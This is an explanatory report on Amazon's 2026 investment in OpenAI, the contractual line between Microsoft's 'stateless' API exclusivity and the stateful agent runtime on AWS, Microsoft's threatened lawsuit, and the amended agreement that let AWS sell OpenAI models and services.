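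The investment is now paid in full. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed in an SEC filing on 31 July that it had invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. Lee puts the resulting stake at about 5%. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid.

Amazon's payments in the second quarter look voluntary, because reaching the milestone would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares, and it bought well under half. This is not conclusive, because Amazon redacted the end of the sentence containing that obligation, and the letter allowed partial purchases where the law prevented a full one. The final $21.3 billion could have been either voluntary or compulsory. If Amazon thought OpenAI had become more valuable since February, it had a reason to buy early, because the price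 per share was still the one agreed then.

The $13.7 billion also probably came after Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April. In its first-quarter report, filed at the end of April, Amazon disclosed a $5 billion investment in Anthropic made after 31 March but no further payment to OpenAI. One of the hidden conditions could have concerned Microsoft's rights, but the timing is weak evidence for that, and Amazon was free to waive its conditions.

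Under the letter's terms, full payment ended the commitment. OpenAI could then no longer lose the $35 billion if the collaboration agreement collapsed, and Amazon would have to rely on the remedies in that agreement, which the letter leaves intact and does not cap.

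## Stateless and stateful: the line between Azure's rights and Amazon's

Amazon's deal had to fit around rights that Microsoft already held. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to develop some products with other companies. According to OpenAI, "API products developed with third parties will be exclusive to Azure", while non-API products could run on any cloud.

The companies did not publish a definition of an API product. Almost every cloud service has an API, so if having one made a service an API product, nearly anything that OpenAI and Amazon built together for developers belonged on Azure. If the term covered only products that exist to give developers access to a model, Amazon could host far more of what the two companies built.

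OpenAI and Microsoft addressed the question in a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day of the Amazon announcement. Three of its points bear on Frontier:

- Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of "stateless" APIs to OpenAI's models.
- If a collaboration between OpenAI and another company, including Amazon, led to stateless API calls to OpenAI's models, Azure would host those calls.
- Azure would continue to host OpenAI's first-party products, the ones it makes and sells under its own name, "including Frontier".

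OpenAI had not used the word "stateless" in the October announcement, yet the companies said in February that their terms had not changed. The contract may have contained the word all along, or the companies may have agreed on an interpretation once Amazon's deal made one necessary. The difference in wording matters most for a stateful API. The October wording seems to reserve it for Azure because it is still an API, but the February wording doesn't cover it.

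### What "state" means

State is the information a system keeps from one request to the next. A stateless service keeps none, so each request has to contain everything needed to answer it. A stateful service keeps a record that later requests can use.

Language models are stateless in this sense. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so the model retains nothing of the exchange. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because it has to process the whole conversation again with each new question, as the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* explains.

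Any agent that works in several steps therefore needs software outside the model to keep its state. The customer's developers provide that software if they use a stateless API, while the supplier provides it as part of a stateful service.

### One refund in five model calls

Suppose a passenger asks an airline for a $400 refund for a cancelled flight, and the airline gives the request to an agent. The agent might need five model calls. The table also shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model receives in each call. The numbers are invented.

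| Call | New information | What the model outputs | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The complaint and the airline's instructions | A request to look up the booking | 1,000 |
| 2 | The booking | A request to check the flight record | 1,500 |
| 3 | The flight record | A proposed refund of $400, for a manager to approve | 2,000 |
| 4 | The manager's approval | A request to pay the $400 | 2,500 |
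| 5 | Confirmation of the payment | A letter to the passenger | 3,000 |

With a stateless API, the airline's own software keeps track of the case. After each call, it saves the model's output, carries out the lookup or payment, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. The airline sends 10,000 tokens in total, although the final record is 3,000 tokens long.

Resending text is easier than the software's other tasks. The manager may not approve the refund until the next morning, so the software has to store the unfinished case overnight and resume it. By then the agent's login to the payment system may have expired. If the server crashes just after making the payment, the software has to detect on restart that the payment was made, or it could pay again and the passenger would receive $800.

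OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes these burdens in general terms, saying that developers have to work out how to store state, use tools, handle errors and resume long tasks. In *OpenAI launches stateful AI on AWS, signaling a control plane power shift* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, blamed most failed pilots on problems such as lost context, mismatched permissions and expired logins, but gave no figures.

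OpenAI and Amazon proposed the Stateful Runtime Environment to take over much of this work. It would run inside the customer's AWS environment and carry what OpenAI called "working context" from one step to the next. For the refund, that context might include:

- **Memory and history:** the complaint, the booking and the model's earlier outputs.
- **Tool and workflow state:** the fact that the manager has approved the refund and that the payment has gone through.
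- **Environment use:** any files the agent has opened or programs it has run.
- **Identity and permissions:** a rule that this agent may pay refunds of up to $500 but may not change bookings.

The airline's developers would then write the refund rules and connect the booking and payment systems, and the runtime would keep track of each case. The runtime was still a planned product in February, and OpenAI did not explain details such as how it would recover from a crash or how much of the history it would pass to the model at each step. In April, Sam Altman told the newsletter Stratechery that it was still unclear whether an agent should log in with an employee's account or have its own.

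The model still has to run five times. The runtime can store the flight record, but the model can use it to propose a refund only if the runtime supplies it. OpenAI's ordinary API works in a similar way when OpenAI stores the conversation for the developer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, each request to generate text is "independent and stateless", and OpenAI counts all the earlier text in a chain as input on every call. In the example, the airline would send much less text over the network but still pay for 10,000 input tokens.

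### Where the runtime's model calls would run

The five calls inside the runtime create a problem for the joint statement. Each could count as a stateless OpenAI model call that results from a collaboration with Amazon. If so, Azure had to host all five, so Microsoft's machines would have run the model while the runtime on Bedrock kept the records.

OpenAI and Amazon evidently intended something different. They planned to use Amazon's Trainium chips to support demand for the runtime, and they said in their announcement that such environments would be "trained to run optimally on AWS's infrastructure". That plan makes sense if a call inside the runtime doesn't count as an "API call" under the contract, because the customer never sends it. The airline submits a refund case, and the runtime decides when to call the model.

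The clearest evidence came two months later, on 24 April, when Ben Thompson of Stratechery interviewed Altman and Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, about Bedrock Managed Agents, a service they were about to announce. During the interview, Altman referred to it by the initials of the Stateful Runtime Environment. Garman said that the models would run partly on Trainium and partly on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the whole system would stay inside the customer's private network on AWS. This would not be possible if the runtime sent every model call to Azure.

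Microsoft and OpenAI announced their amended agreement three days after the interview, so Altman may have known that the restriction was about to end. But Thompson asked about the Microsoft deal as it then stood, and Altman defended the service on those terms. He agreed that the distinction was between direct access to the API, which Azure offered, and a managed service on Amazon.

### Two ways to buy Frontier

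It is less clear where Frontier itself would have run. VentureBeat reported that customers who bought it from OpenAI would use it on Azure, while for those who bought it through AWS, "the entire application" would run on AWS. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* made the narrower claim that customers who bought through AWS would run inference on Bedrock, while those who bought directly would use Azure.

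Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the joint statement. Microsoft and OpenAI said Azure would continue to host Frontier, without making an exception for copies sold by Amazon. GeekWire understood the statement to cover those copies. VentureBeat also wrote that the Frontier application would remain on Azure, one paragraph before describing a version that ran entirely on AWS.

InfoQ's version is easier to reconcile with the statement, because Azure could have hosted Frontier's management software while the agents ran on AWS. But that division works only if the agents' model calls were not covered by the rule on stateless APIs. InfoQ also reported that rule but did not explain how the two fit together.

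Alternatively, the press may have mixed up two products. VentureBeat corrected its article on 9 March, partly because of errors about where customers could get what it called the "OpenAI Frontier stateful runtime". No product had that name, and OpenAI and Amazon had announced the runtime and the distribution of Frontier as separate parts of the deal. According to a March article in The Information, the companies' description had confused AI buyers. The article distinguished between a service for building custom agents and other OpenAI software, which AWS would sell, for managing them.

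The companies' announcements of 27 February and Amazon's regulatory filings leave several points unconfirmed:

- that a copy of Frontier sold by AWS would run on AWS;
- that its agents would run inference on Bedrock;
- that Frontier's agents would use the Stateful Runtime Environment at all;
- that a customer could choose between Azure and AWS as the host.

In its filing on the deal, Amazon said only that "certain services using OpenAI models" would become available on AWS. That wording is compatible with every version of the arrangement. The unpublished joint collaboration agreement probably covers hosting.

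The joint statement is the best evidence on Frontier, because it names the product and both parties to the Microsoft agreement approved the wording. Frontier's main software was therefore most likely to stay on Azure, whoever sold it. Some of the agents' work could still have run on AWS, and the Trainium commitment suggests OpenAI intended this. VentureBeat's claim about the entire application has the weakest support.

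### Testing the line

OpenAI's Responses API can keep a conversation on OpenAI's servers. A developer sends a new message with the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI supplies the earlier text to the model. By default OpenAI keeps these responses for 30 days, and a related feature stores whole conversations for longer. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends this API over an older one "because it's stateful".

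Microsoft sells the same API and describes it as stateful. In its documentation, Microsoft tells Azure customers to use it for "stateful, multi-turn responses", and the training page *Generate responses with the Responses API* lists "stateful conversations" first among its advantages. In August 2025, before the October agreement, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum called it "a new stateful API" in answer to a question from Captur (2025).

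Microsoft and OpenAI probably used "stateless API" to mean the ordinary way of sending requests to a model, whether or not OpenAI stored the conversation. When the Amazon deal was announced, Altman wrote that "our stateless API will remain exclusive to Azure", which seems to refer to OpenAI's API as a whole. If "stateless" had its ordinary technical meaning in the contract, Microsoft's exclusive right did not cover the main API that OpenAI was urging developers to use. OpenAI could then have offered that API on AWS at any time and would have had little need for a new runtime. There is no sign that either company believed this.

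A developer can also turn the storage off. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, explains that the developer's software then has to save the model's complete output, including encrypted reasoning it cannot read, and send it back with the next request. The model and the API are the same whether storage is on or off, so it would be strange if changing that setting moved a request from Microsoft's exclusive territory into Amazon's.

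Keeping state can still greatly improve results. The same post cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens, after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model's reasoning carried over between turns and the system automatically condensed long histories. But these were settings for OpenAI's API, so a developer did not need a runtime on AWS to benefit from state.

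A service on Bedrock could open a session, save the customer's question, call an OpenAI model once, return the answer and close the session. It would keep state for a few seconds, but the customer would be using it exactly like a stateless API. If keeping state so briefly were enough to fall outside Microsoft's right, Amazon could have sold access to any OpenAI model by adding a little storage.

None of the published terms set a minimum amount of state or number of steps. Altman's distinction between direct access and a managed service fits this case better, because the imaginary service manages almost nothing. Thompson suggested a similar distinction in the interview, saying that offering OpenAI's models alone on AWS was probably not allowed, whereas the new service packaged them with identity, permissions, logging and other controls. Altman called this a "pretty good" description. Even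 so, a customer could use the full runtime to ask one question at a time. OpenAI and Amazon could market the product for long tasks, but it would have been hard to stop customers from using it for short ones.

**Software on AWS that calls a model on Azure.** An airline could keep its agent's memory and permissions on AWS and send each of the five model calls to OpenAI's API, which ran on Azure. This arrangement fits the joint statement best. Scott Bickley of the research firm Info-Tech pointed out in Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026) that Microsoft would be paid for the usage if Frontier merely directed API calls to a model on Azure.

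Garman told Thompson that some AWS customers were already building agents with AgentCore, which includes a memory component, and calling OpenAI's models directly from outside Bedrock. Such an agent is stateful, but every call it makes to the model can be stateless. Because one product can have both stateful and stateless parts, the two terms cannot be used to sort whole products into separate groups.

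The arrangement is less attractive to the airline because its passengers' data leave AWS with every model call and its security staff have to approve another supplier. Amazon was offering the runtime partly to spare customers these problems, so a version that depended on Azure would have lost much of its appeal.

### How much of the line is technical

A company that uses a bare API has to build a good deal of software before it can trust an agent with refunds, and a stateful runtime can supply much of it. Altman also argued that the model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, are becoming harder to separate. OpenAI develops the two together, partly by adjusting the model in the later stages of training. Altman said that when Codex does something impressive, he often cannot tell whether the model or the harness is responsible. He acknowledged that this view suits OpenAI's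 interests.

But none of this determines which cloud should run the model. Either Azure or AWS could perform the calculation that produces the proposed refund, and it is the same kind of calculation whether the airline's software or Amazon's runtime requests it. AWS could already keep an agent's state before the deal, because AgentCore did so for agents that used other companies' models. Its customers lacked OpenAI's leading models inside Bedrock. The runtime would give them those models along with the state-keeping, and Microsoft's exclusive right concerned access to the models.

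The line was therefore mainly contractual. It seems to have separated selling access to a model from selling a service that contains one, with "stateless" and "stateful" as rough labels for the two. Bickley said OpenAI was exploiting a "loophole" between the terms and thought the Microsoft agreement's boundaries were unclear, "likely by design". The contract may contain a precise definition, but the companies have not published one.

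Where the line fell mattered more as agents became more common. Altman told Thompson that AI use would next shift from exchanging text with a model to having agents work inside companies. If he was right and every managed agent counted as stateful, Azure's exclusive rights would have covered a shrinking part of the market. Microsoft would still have received a share of OpenAI's revenue from other clouds, but its own cloud would have lost an advantage over Amazon's. Less than three weeks after signing the joint statement, Microsoft was reportedly considering a lawsuit.

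## Did selling Frontier through AWS conflict with Azure's exclusivity?

No published term stopped AWS from selling Frontier. Microsoft seems to have objected because, after a sale, the customer's agents would use OpenAI's models, and those models might run on Amazon's machines. No court considered the question, and Microsoft and OpenAI largely ended the argument by amending their agreement on 27 April 2026.

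### The report of a possible lawsuit

On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. Reuters summarised the report in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50b Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal* (The Financial Express, 2026). Microsoft executives reportedly believed that Amazon and OpenAI's approach was not feasible and would violate "the spirit, if not the letter" of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. The companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier launched. That presumably meant its launch on AWS, because OpenAI had been offering the platform to a few customers since 5 February.

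An unnamed source on Microsoft's side told the newspaper, "We will sue them if they breach it." OpenAI may not yet have done anything that could count as a breach. Amazon had announced the Stateful Runtime Environment but had not released it, and there was no sign that AWS had sold Frontier to anyone. The companies were also still negotiating, which gave the source a reason to sound confident.

Microsoft was milder in public, saying it trusted OpenAI to meet its legal obligations. TechSpot noted that Microsoft did not deny considering a lawsuit. Amazon and OpenAI declined to comment, although OpenAI reportedly believed the two deals were compatible.

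Some of the coverage misstated Microsoft's rights. Thurrott's *Microsoft Could Sue OpenAI for Contract Breach* said Microsoft had exclusive rights to "stateful" use of OpenAI's APIs, but the February joint statement had reserved stateless use for Microsoft. The article also described a right of first refusal that Microsoft had given up in October 2025.

### The case for a breach

Microsoft has not published its legal argument. The press accounts and the October 2025 terms suggest one with three premises:

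1. API products that OpenAI developed with other companies had to be exclusive to Azure.
2. Frontier, as sold through AWS, would give customers access to OpenAI's models through an API, whatever Amazon called it.
3. The resulting model calls would run outside Azure.

If all three were true, OpenAI would have broken its agreement. Amazon was not a party to that agreement, so a claim against Amazon would have needed another basis, such as inducing the breach.

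OpenAI had itself published the rule on API products and did not dispute it. But the rule covered products developed with third parties, and OpenAI had launched Frontier three weeks before the Amazon deal. It was developing the runtime with Amazon. TechSpot describes the dispute as mainly about the runtime, while Tom's Hardware says Microsoft's complaint was about access to Frontier on Bedrock. If AWS had only sold Frontier while Azure hosted it and ran its models, it is hard to see which published term OpenAI would have broken. Microsoft's case therefore depended on the runtime, or on some other way for Frontier's agents to use OpenAI's models on AWS.

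OpenAI could also point out that Microsoft had said in the joint statement of 27 February that collaborations like Amazon's were "always contemplated" under their agreements. It was awkward for Microsoft to threaten to sue within three weeks of saying this. But the same statement reserved for Azure any stateless API calls that resulted from such a collaboration, so Microsoft could consistently accept the partnership on that condition and object if OpenAI planned to ignore it.

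**Access through an API.** OpenAI mainly replied that a stateful runtime is not an API product. According to TechSpot, OpenAI argued that Microsoft's rights covered only stateless models, and that OpenAI could build products with other companies if it did not offer them primarily as APIs. On this view, the airline in the refund example would be buying a managed service, because the airline itself would never send a request to a model.

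Microsoft answered that nobody could build a working business system on this scale without relying on stateless API calls. Its description of the technology is correct, as the five model calls in the refund example show.

But if every product that depends on calls to a model were an API product, ChatGPT would be one too. OpenAI would then have almost no non-API products, and its permission to offer them on any cloud would have been nearly useless. Courts usually avoid reading a contract in a way that leaves one of its terms with no effect.

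A better argument for Microsoft was that the runtime was close enough to an API to fall under the rule, even though ChatGPT was not. ChatGPT is a finished application, whereas the runtime was a tool on which developers would build their own software, much as they do with an API. Microsoft could add that the February statement covered calls that "result from a collaboration" and did not require the customer to send them.

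OpenAI could have avoided a conflict with Azure's exclusivity by sending the runtime's model calls to Azure. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* interprets the deal roughly this way: the runtime fell outside Microsoft's right, and Azure would host any stateless calls that came from the collaboration. Microsoft would then have been paid for running the models and had much less to complain about.

OpenAI and Amazon seem to have been planning a product whose models would run on AWS, and this reply doesn't defend that product. If Microsoft won the argument, they could have redesigned the runtime to send the calls to Azure.

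### Why outsiders could not settle it

The case therefore depended mainly on the second premise, particularly on whether a model call made inside a managed service counted as access through an API. The answer depended on how the contract defined its terms, so even an exact explanation of how the runtime worked would not by itself settle the question.

The available descriptions of the contract differ. Jackson (2026), in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*, follows the Financial Times in describing an agreement that required all access to OpenAI's models to go through Azure. A clause that broad would probably have covered the runtime. The published rule covered only "API products", which gave OpenAI more freedom to sell Frontier through AWS. Journalists may have simplified a narrow clause, or the companies may have published a simplified version of a broad one.

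According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon told employees never to say that the runtime "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it, and to use phrases such as "powered by" or "integrates with" instead. This suggests that Amazon's lawyers considered the words "access" and "call" risky, as they would have been if the contract used them. But cautious lawyers often give such instructions even when they expect to win, and the wording of a sales presentation would not have changed where the models ran.

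On the published terms, OpenAI had the stronger case for letting AWS sell Frontier. The case for the runtime was much less clear. A judge would have needed the contract's definition of an API product, any rule on indirect access, and probably some evidence of what the two sides meant in October.

### The spirit of the agreement

The executives' complaint about the spirit of the agreement is separate, because OpenAI could have complied with its wording and still taken away much of what Microsoft had bargained for. Azure's exclusivity gave companies a reason to choose Microsoft's cloud if they wanted OpenAI's best models alongside their other systems. With the runtime, AWS customers could have used those models on AWS, at least for building agents.

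But the October agreement also allowed OpenAI to develop products with other companies and put some of them on rival clouds. In the same agreement, Microsoft had its 27% stake confirmed and received a promise of $250 billion in Azure spending. OpenAI had just negotiated the freedom to use other clouds, so it is hard to say that using it violated the spirit of the agreement.

The complaint would also have been hard to win in court. American law generally requires parties to a contract to deal in good faith, but courts are reluctant to use that duty to add a restriction that two large companies with good lawyers left out. The agreement's governing law is also not public. When Microsoft's executives spoke of "the spirit, if not the letter", they may have been admitting that they were less sure the deal broke the contract's actual terms.

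### Whether Microsoft ever sued

Microsoft does not appear to have filed a lawsuit. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, wrote on 27 April that Microsoft had "made some noises" about disputing the deal but had taken no legal action, and no suit seems to have been reported since. A private arbitration could have gone unnoticed, but there was little time for one because Microsoft and OpenAI announced their amendment only 40 days after the Financial Times story.

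Microsoft had several reasons to settle. Windows Central's *Microsoft is reportedly considering suing OpenAI after Amazon’s $50B deal* considered a suit highly unlikely, partly because regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were already investigating Microsoft's licensing practices. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and a person close to Microsoft said, "The last thing OpenAI needs is another court case right now." That gave Microsoft some leverage, but a failed listing would also have hurt Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

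Microsoft would also have been suing a very large customer. OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial orders. Info-Tech analyst Scott Bickley told Network World on the day of the story that such threats were "standard fare" among large technology companies and that negotiation would probably resolve this one.

### The amended agreement of 27 April 2026

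Microsoft and OpenAI published the same short list of new terms. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Subject | Before | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales on other clouds | Non-API products only, with an exception for US national security customers | All OpenAI products |
| Order of release | No rule disclosed | First on Azure, with an exception |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
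| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI or through 2030 | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

The term allowing OpenAI to offer all its products on any cloud removed the first premise of the case for a breach. Even if the runtime is an API product and its model calls run on Amazon's chips, neither would now break the Microsoft agreement. OpenAI and AWS opened their first previews on Bedrock the next day.

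The two companies' announcement did not mention Amazon or the threatened lawsuit, so it is unclear whether Microsoft formally gave up any claim over the earlier deal. To Foley, the amendment seemed to give Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening. That is true of computing, which OpenAI was already buying from Amazon and Google, but AWS could not sell OpenAI's leading models on Bedrock until after the amendment.

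Microsoft gave OpenAI this permission but had no power to release OpenAI from its promises to Amazon. Amazon could therefore still have objected if OpenAI had let Google Cloud sell Frontier in May, even though Microsoft no longer could.

Azure remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products ship there first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception applies only when Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Foley takes it to mean unable or unwilling, which makes more sense. The companies did not say how much of a head start Azure gets, so even an hour would satisfy the published wording.

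They also did not explain what it means for a product to ship on Azure. If it means that Microsoft can sell every OpenAI product, the term conflicts with AWS's exclusive right to distribute Frontier. If it means only that the product must run on Azure, there is no conflict, because Azure was already hosting Frontier. The narrower meaning is more likely, since OpenAI had a strong reason not to contradict its agreement with Amazon while most or all of Amazon's further $35 billion was unpaid.

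Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI may now license the same technology to others. On its October 2025 quarterly earnings call, Microsoft had told investors that its exclusive rights to the technology and Azure's API exclusivity would last "until AGI or through 2030". Microsoft therefore gave up at most four years and eight months of exclusivity.

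In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Two days after the amendment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that the company had a "royalty free" frontier model until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it".

OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped and continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In February, the companies had said that their definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI could thus no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, called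 the new predictability "a real positive for us".

OpenAI gained a cap on what it will pay. According to Reuters (2026), The Information reported in May that the cap was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Neither company has confirmed the figure, which is also the size of OpenAI's first computing contract with AWS.

If the cap is $38 billion and the rate is 20%, as the press has reported, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. If the count began in late April 2026, OpenAI's revenue would have to average about $41 billion a year to reach the cap before the end of 2030, and the cap would save it nothing if revenue were lower.

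Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts OpenAI's estimated saving from the cap at $97 billion through 2030. Added to the $38 billion cap, this implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid Microsoft $135 billion, which is 20% of $675 billion in revenue. The estimate therefore depends on a very optimistic sales forecast.

### What each side gained

OpenAI wanted to reach more customers. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, wrote in an internal memo in April that the original partnership terms had limited its ability to reach companies, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz (2026). This suggests OpenAI did not think the stateful runtime was enough. The runtime might have let it sell agents on AWS, but customers who only wanted to call an OpenAI model from Bedrock would still have had to get it elsewhere.

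Microsoft gave up an advantage that it could not fully use at the time. Hood said on the April call that demand for Azure exceeded capacity and that she expected shortages to last at least through 2026. If a customer moved its OpenAI work to AWS, Microsoft could probably sell the freed capacity to someone else. The loss could become more serious once Azure has spare capacity and Microsoft needs to attract customers to use it.

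Foley's colleagues at Directions on Microsoft saw other benefits. Wes Miller thought the amendment should help distract regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft. David Berry said Microsoft could now choose the best models from any maker, while OpenAI would have to be among the best to attract cloud providers. Microsoft could offer other companies' models before April, though, so Berry's point is more about where the market is heading than about the new terms.

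### What Microsoft earns when AWS sells OpenAI's products

Before the amendment, Microsoft's revenue share covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft and OpenAI kept the percentage the same in April and announced no exception for Amazon, so Microsoft is probably paid when a company buys ChatGPT Enterprise in AWS Marketplace or uses GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock. It is not public whether OpenAI calculates the share before or after AWS takes its cut.

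The $38 billion cap on these payments makes their value to Microsoft harder to judge. Suppose Amazon's sales bring OpenAI an extra $1 billion, and Microsoft receives 20% of it, or $200 million. If OpenAI would never have reached the cap, Microsoft is $200 million better off. If OpenAI was going to reach it anyway, Microsoft gets the money sooner, but its total doesn't change.

Microsoft has more to gain when it sells OpenAI's models itself, because it no longer owes OpenAI a share of the revenue. OpenAI still earns money when a customer buys from it directly or through AWS. The amendment therefore gave OpenAI a new financial reason to help Amazon win customers from Azure.

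Microsoft can earn money from an AWS sale in two other ways. If Azure hosts part of the product, as Microsoft and OpenAI said it would for Frontier, OpenAI has to pay Microsoft for that computing no matter who makes the sale. Microsoft also still owned about 25% of OpenAI in June 2026, so it benefits if Amazon's sales make OpenAI more valuable.

In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share. In *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, Bishop (2026) reports that the figure for the following quarter was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. The annual figure combines the revenue share with what OpenAI pays for Azure, so it does not show how much Microsoft earned from sales made by Amazon.

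## What AWS and other clouds have sold since April 2026

Between April and December 2026, AWS began selling OpenAI's leading models, its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise. There is no public evidence, such as a marketplace listing, technical documentation or a named customer, that AWS has sold Frontier. OpenAI and Amazon don't appear to have announced whether they kept, narrowed or dropped AWS's exclusive right.

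Cloud companies usually release products in stages. In a limited preview, the provider chooses which customers may try the product. A public preview is open to customers generally, but the product may still change. General availability is the normal commercial release.

| Date (2026) | Cloud | What it offered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | AWS | OpenAI models, Codex, Bedrock Managed Agents | Limited preview |
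| 1 June | AWS | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Codex | General availability |
| 9 July | AWS | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | General availability |
| 11 August | AWS | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive security work | Eligible customers only |
| 8 September | AWS | GPT-6 Astra | General availability |
| 29 September | AWS | Bedrock Managed Agents | Preview (public by 1 December) |
| 21 October | Google Cloud | OpenAI models, Codex | Announced; a few pilots by 20 November |
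| 9 November | AWS | ChatGPT Enterprise | On sale in AWS Marketplace |
| By 20 November | Oracle | OpenAI API, Codex, ChatGPT Work | On sale to US customers |
| 1 December | AWS | GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna for security work | Eligible customers only |

These offers cover models, applications and a service for building agents. Nothing in the companies' descriptions suggests that any offer includes the Frontier platform.

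### From models to ChatGPT Enterprise on AWS

The first previews opened the day after Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement. OpenAI included GPT-5.5 in that day's launches. But AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said GPT-5.4 was available immediately and GPT-5.5 would follow within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*. Both models and Codex became generally available on 1 June, while Managed Agents stayed in preview.

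OpenAI titled its June announcement "OpenAI frontier models and Codex are now available on AWS". It promised to bring more of its products to AWS, giving its security programme Daybreak as the one example. OpenAI did not mention the Frontier platform, which AWS had held the right to distribute for three months.

With Codex, AWS mainly sells use of the model. A developer runs OpenAI's Codex program in a terminal, a desktop app or a code editor and sets it to send model calls to Bedrock, where AWS runs the model. In September, Amazon (2026) told customers they could connect OpenAI's ChatGPT Work application to GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock in the same way.

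ChatGPT Enterprise is a better guide to how AWS might sell Frontier. Companies that buy it through AWS Marketplace get the same features as OpenAI's direct customers and receive new ones at the same time, so OpenAI seems to run one service for everyone while AWS handles the purchase and billing. Eligible customers can also buy versions for healthcare and financial services, according to Newsroom America's *ChatGPT Enterprise Launches in AWS Marketplace* (2026).

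The package includes dots, personal agents that stay active in the background. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September at DevDay, its annual developer conference. According to a Chinese account of the event, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), OpenAI also announced "specialist dots", which an employer sets up for jobs such as accounting, marketing or legal work. Specialist dots sound a lot like Frontier's "AI coworkers". If the AWS package includes specialist dots, a company can now buy something close to a Frontier agent through AWS without buying Frontier.

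OpenAI and AWS announced their latest additions on 1 December at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Most concerned security. Eligible customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to look for exploitable flaws in their own software, and OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Cyber would follow soon. OpenAI is also paying for up to $25 million in AWS credits for companies in essential services, enough for 500 companies at $50,000 each, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). Companies can spend the credits only on qualifying Daybreak models, and only until the end of March 2027.

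The announcement closest to Frontier was that engineers from AWS, OpenAI and the OpenAI Deployment Company will work together inside customers' AWS environments. The Deployment Company's engineers also install Frontier, so a joint team could presumably set it up for an AWS customer, but OpenAI does not appear to have said that any team will.

### How Bedrock Managed Agents works

Managed Agents is a service for building agents that run on AWS and use OpenAI's models. It has three main parts, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*:

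- OpenAI's models, which run on Bedrock and decide what the agent should do next.
- The Codex harness, the software around the model, which keeps track of the work, calls tools and coordinates other agents.
- Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's own agent platform, which by default provides the computing environment where the agent works.

In the airline refund example, the airline's developers would describe the refund procedure in a "skill", a set of instructions that the agent can reuse. They would also give the agent its own AWS identity, with permission to read bookings and pay refunds but not change bookings. The harness would then make the five model calls on Bedrock and carry out the lookups and the payment between them.

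The agent can open files and run programs in the environment that AgentCore provides. The service keeps memory across sessions, so the case can wait overnight for a manager's approval. It also logs every action, so if the airline finds that it paid a passenger twice, its staff can trace which agent made the second payment.

Codex is a coding agent, but its harness can also suit refunds, because writing software and handling a refund both require an agent to choose a step, use a tool, check the result and continue. OpenAI already uses the same harness for ChatGPT Work and dots, which do general office work.

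OpenAI made the harness open source at DevDay, according to 凤凰网. A capable engineering team could run it on its own AWS servers and connect it to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. That team would have less reason to pay for Managed Agents, but it would have to build and maintain memory, permissions and logging itself.

AWS says the agent's runtime and the model's inference both stay inside AWS, so all five model calls in the refund example would run on Amazon's cloud. The February joint statement had left doubt about whether Microsoft would allow this.

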